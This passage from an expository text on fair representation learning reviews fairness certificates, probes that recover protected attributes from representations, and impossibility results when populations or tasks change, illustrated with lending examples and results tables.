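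Jovanović and colleagues tested a certificate on the Health data. They trained 24 classifiers on one representation, half to predict the label and half to be as unfair as possible. The certificate's upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points, and every classifier stayed below it. The neural network from their main comparison had 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points. Some other classifiers trained for accuracy had larger gaps, so a test with a single type of classifier would have understated the unfairness.

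Certificates get looser as accuracy rises. The table shows the results when Jovanović and colleagues raised the maximum number of cells under two groups of settings, one favoring fairness and the other accuracy. Gaps and certificates are in percentage points.

| Maximum cells | Accuracy (fair) | Gap | Certificate | Accuracy (accurate) | Gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 78.6% | 8.1 | 13.8 |
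| 5 | 76.0% | 0.1 | 3.5 | 79.9% | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.7 | 4.1 | 80.2% | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.8 | 7.2 | 81.0% | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 | 8.2 | 81.2% | 5.8 | 30.3 |

Under the accurate settings, going from 3 to 50 cells raised accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled the certificate, although the measured gap fell. Part of the certificate's increase is real, because more cells help a hostile head tell the groups apart. The rest comes from statistical uncertainty, because each cell contains fewer people and the 4% chance of error must cover more cells. The accurate settings also set aside only 10% of the training data for validation, compared with 50% for the fair ones. More data would reduce this uncertainty.

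A later method lets the bank choose the limit in advance. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FRG, which trains an encoder and then a separate adversary. FRG measures the adversary's parity gap on held-out records and returns no encoder if the upper confidence limit on that gap exceeds the bank's chosen limit. It doesn't try again on the same records, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

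Luo and colleagues trained each method on 20 random training sets from each of three datasets, with an allowed failure rate of 10%. FRG stayed within its limits at least 90% of the time. LAFTR, FCRL and two other methods met the limits on validation data but often broke them on test data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the desired limit.

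FRG's tighter figures depend on a stronger assumption. Its proof requires the best possible adversary, but the trained adversary only approximates it, so a hostile user with a better model could find a gap that the test missed. FARE's certificate doesn't have this weakness.

### Fair predictions and a hidden attribute

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, separate two claims that papers often conflate: that a particular head makes fair decisions from Z, and that nobody can predict S from Z. If Z fully hides S, every head satisfies demographic parity, but one fair head doesn't show that Z hides S.

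Cerrato and colleagues tested both claims for eight methods on six datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they drew 15 random splits of the data and trained at 11 fairness weights on each, which gave nearly 8,000 representations. They then tried to predict S from each representation using AutoML software, which automatically tries many model types and settings. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits.

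The methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and fair decisions, but they differed greatly in how well they hid S. When a method added randomness to Z or rounded its values to a few levels, AutoML predicted S little better than chance at high fairness weights. When a method was deterministic and did no rounding, as with adversarial training, a normalizing flow and Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, AutoML predicted S much better than chance at many or all weights. On COMPAS, the adversarial method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fair decisions, but AutoML could still predict S from its representation.

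One explanation from Cerrato and colleagues is that the heads predicted the label poorly. When S and the label are related, such heads also tend to treat the groups alike. McNamara and colleagues warned about the same problem in 2017.

Cerrato and colleagues also prove that a deterministic network keeps all the information about S if every layer is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. They apply this to networks with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which is too broad because the weights must also be one-to-one. For example, a layer that multiplies a column by zero deletes that column, whatever the activation function. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Training can push the two groups' representations close together without merging them, and a strong enough probe can still separate them.

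Shkabrii and colleagues found the same pattern in the Fair Space, the part of the embedding that FairSplit's head uses. On CelebA, where FairSplit had cut the parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points, a nonlinear probe still recovered sex from the Fair Space with 94.5% balanced accuracy. A hostile user could use that probe as the head and get a parity gap of 2 × 0.945 − 1, or 89 points. Even a linear probe reached 88.2%, compared with 85.7% on the embedding from plain training.

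With frozen CLIP features, linear probes predicted sex from the Fair Space with balanced accuracies of 50% to 64% over four tasks, compared with 98% or more after plain training. Nonlinear probes still reached 89% to 97%.

The next table shows balanced accuracy on two tabular datasets. Each probe used the same input as the method's own classifier. COMPAS has four groups, so random guessing would score 25%.

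| Method | Adult, linear probe | Adult, nonlinear | COMPAS, linear | COMPAS, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 71.7% | 79.1% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| HSIC on predictions | 72.0% | 78.6% | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% | 25.3% | 35.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

As expected, the penalty on predictions left S almost as easy to recover as plain training did. On COMPAS, FairSplit hid S from linear probes and partly from nonlinear ones. On Adult, a nonlinear probe recovered S about equally well from every method's representation, although FairSplit's own head had a parity gap of only 1.0 point. Shkabrii and colleagues say their method reduces dependence on S but does not remove S entirely.

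### When the population changes

Even a representation that hides S perfectly in one dataset may not stay fair in another population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population.

To prove this, suppose a head approves some people and refuses others. It must then approve people in one group and refuse people in the other. In a population made up only of those people, the parity gap is 100 points. A representation can avoid this only by giving everyone the same Z.

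No real population is that extreme, but smaller changes matter too. Suppose that at a new branch, group A's applicants fall into the three cells above in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and group B's in shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The best adversary's balanced accuracy is now 0.75, so a head can have a gap of 0.5, which exceeds the old limit of 0.2 even though the encoder hasn't changed.

Lechner and colleagues give a different example, in which the training data has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37 applicants. The change in group sizes alone would not alter the parity gap, because each approval rate is a share of one group. The guarantee fails only when the mix of people within a group changes.

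A small change also does limited damage, because the statistical distance between the groups can grow by at most the sum of the distances that each group's distribution has moved. In the example, group A moved by 0.2 and group B by 0.1, so the limit could rise from 0.2 to at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, which it did. If each group had moved by 0.02, the new limit would be at most 0.24.

Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015, tested it on data from 2016, and found that it did somewhat worse. If this happens, a bank can recompute the certificate on recent applicants without changing the encoder, but it needs to know each applicant's group.

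A user can also break the guarantee by adding features. Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair alone and completely unfair together. Suppose Z is a coin flip, and the bank has another column that equals Z for group A and the opposite of Z for group B. Each column looks random on its own, but comparing them reveals everyone's group. A certificate therefore covers only heads that use Z alone.

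### When the task changes

Equalized odds also depends on the label. If the bank has one known task, an encoder could in principle output only whether each person would repay. Every head would then satisfy equalized odds, because it would have to treat all repayers alike and all defaulters alike.

Lechner and colleagues show that this fails with two tasks, even in the same population. Suppose Z also perfectly reveals who would use a credit card. A hostile lender could approve loans according to card use, which satisfies equalized odds only if card use is equally common among repayers in both groups, and also among defaulters. The card team could misuse repayment in the same way, so repayment must be equally common among card users in both groups, and also among non-users. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have the same repayment rate, unless one label is the reverse of the other.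 If half of group A and a quarter of group B repay, no encoder can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also make every head fair.

The theorem assumes perfect accuracy and exact fairness, which no real system has. It therefore rules out the strongest form of the promise, but does not rule out versions that allow small fairness gaps and imperfect predictions.

### When partial protection is enough

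Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is possible when the population is fixed and the designer has data from it. A credit bureau comes close to meeting these conditions if it serves one type of loan and checks its certificate as applicants change, but not if it publishes one representation for all purposes.

The other reply is to accept approximate fairness. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (*Fair Representation*, 2021) argue that a representation can give approximate guarantees for several group criteria at once, even for unknown tasks, and exact guarantees when the criteria are compatible. Jovanović and colleagues object that the method's reported figures are not strict certificates, because they come from an estimated distance between the groups and ignore the error in that estimate.

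*The Pokémon Theorem* gives the price of approximate fairness. For a yes/no decision in either group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / base-rate gap

where the odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. If the base-rate gap is 0.25 and the bank wants TPR − FPR = 0.6, the two fairness gaps must add up to at least 0.15. In tests on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data, adversarial, variational and prototype encoders obeyed this limit, but most were well short of it. They gave up more fairness than they had to for the predictive power they kept.

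How much leakage is acceptable also depends on the user. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users from accuracy-driven ones, who want good predictions and ignore fairness. For an accuracy-driven user, only the most accurate heads need to be fair. In FairSplit's results on frozen image models, the parity gap roughly halved on a new task, which is evidence for this weaker protection. Not every method provides it reliably. When Luo and colleagues reused representations of the Health data for a new task, LAFTR and two other methods broke the fairness limit more often than on the original task.

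Protecting against a hostile user can make decisions worse. McNamara and colleagues measure this with the cost of mistrust, which is the extra loss, counting both prediction errors and unfairness, when the bank sees only the cleaned data instead of the full data. If the encoder merges two kinds of applicants, the bank has to treat them alike. This adds no loss if the best policy is to approve both, but if the best policy is to approve one kind and refuse the other, the bank will get one of them wrong. In experiments on Adult and on ProPublica's data about reoffending, the cost of mistrust rose as the encoder hid S more strongly, although the error in predicting the label rose only slightly.
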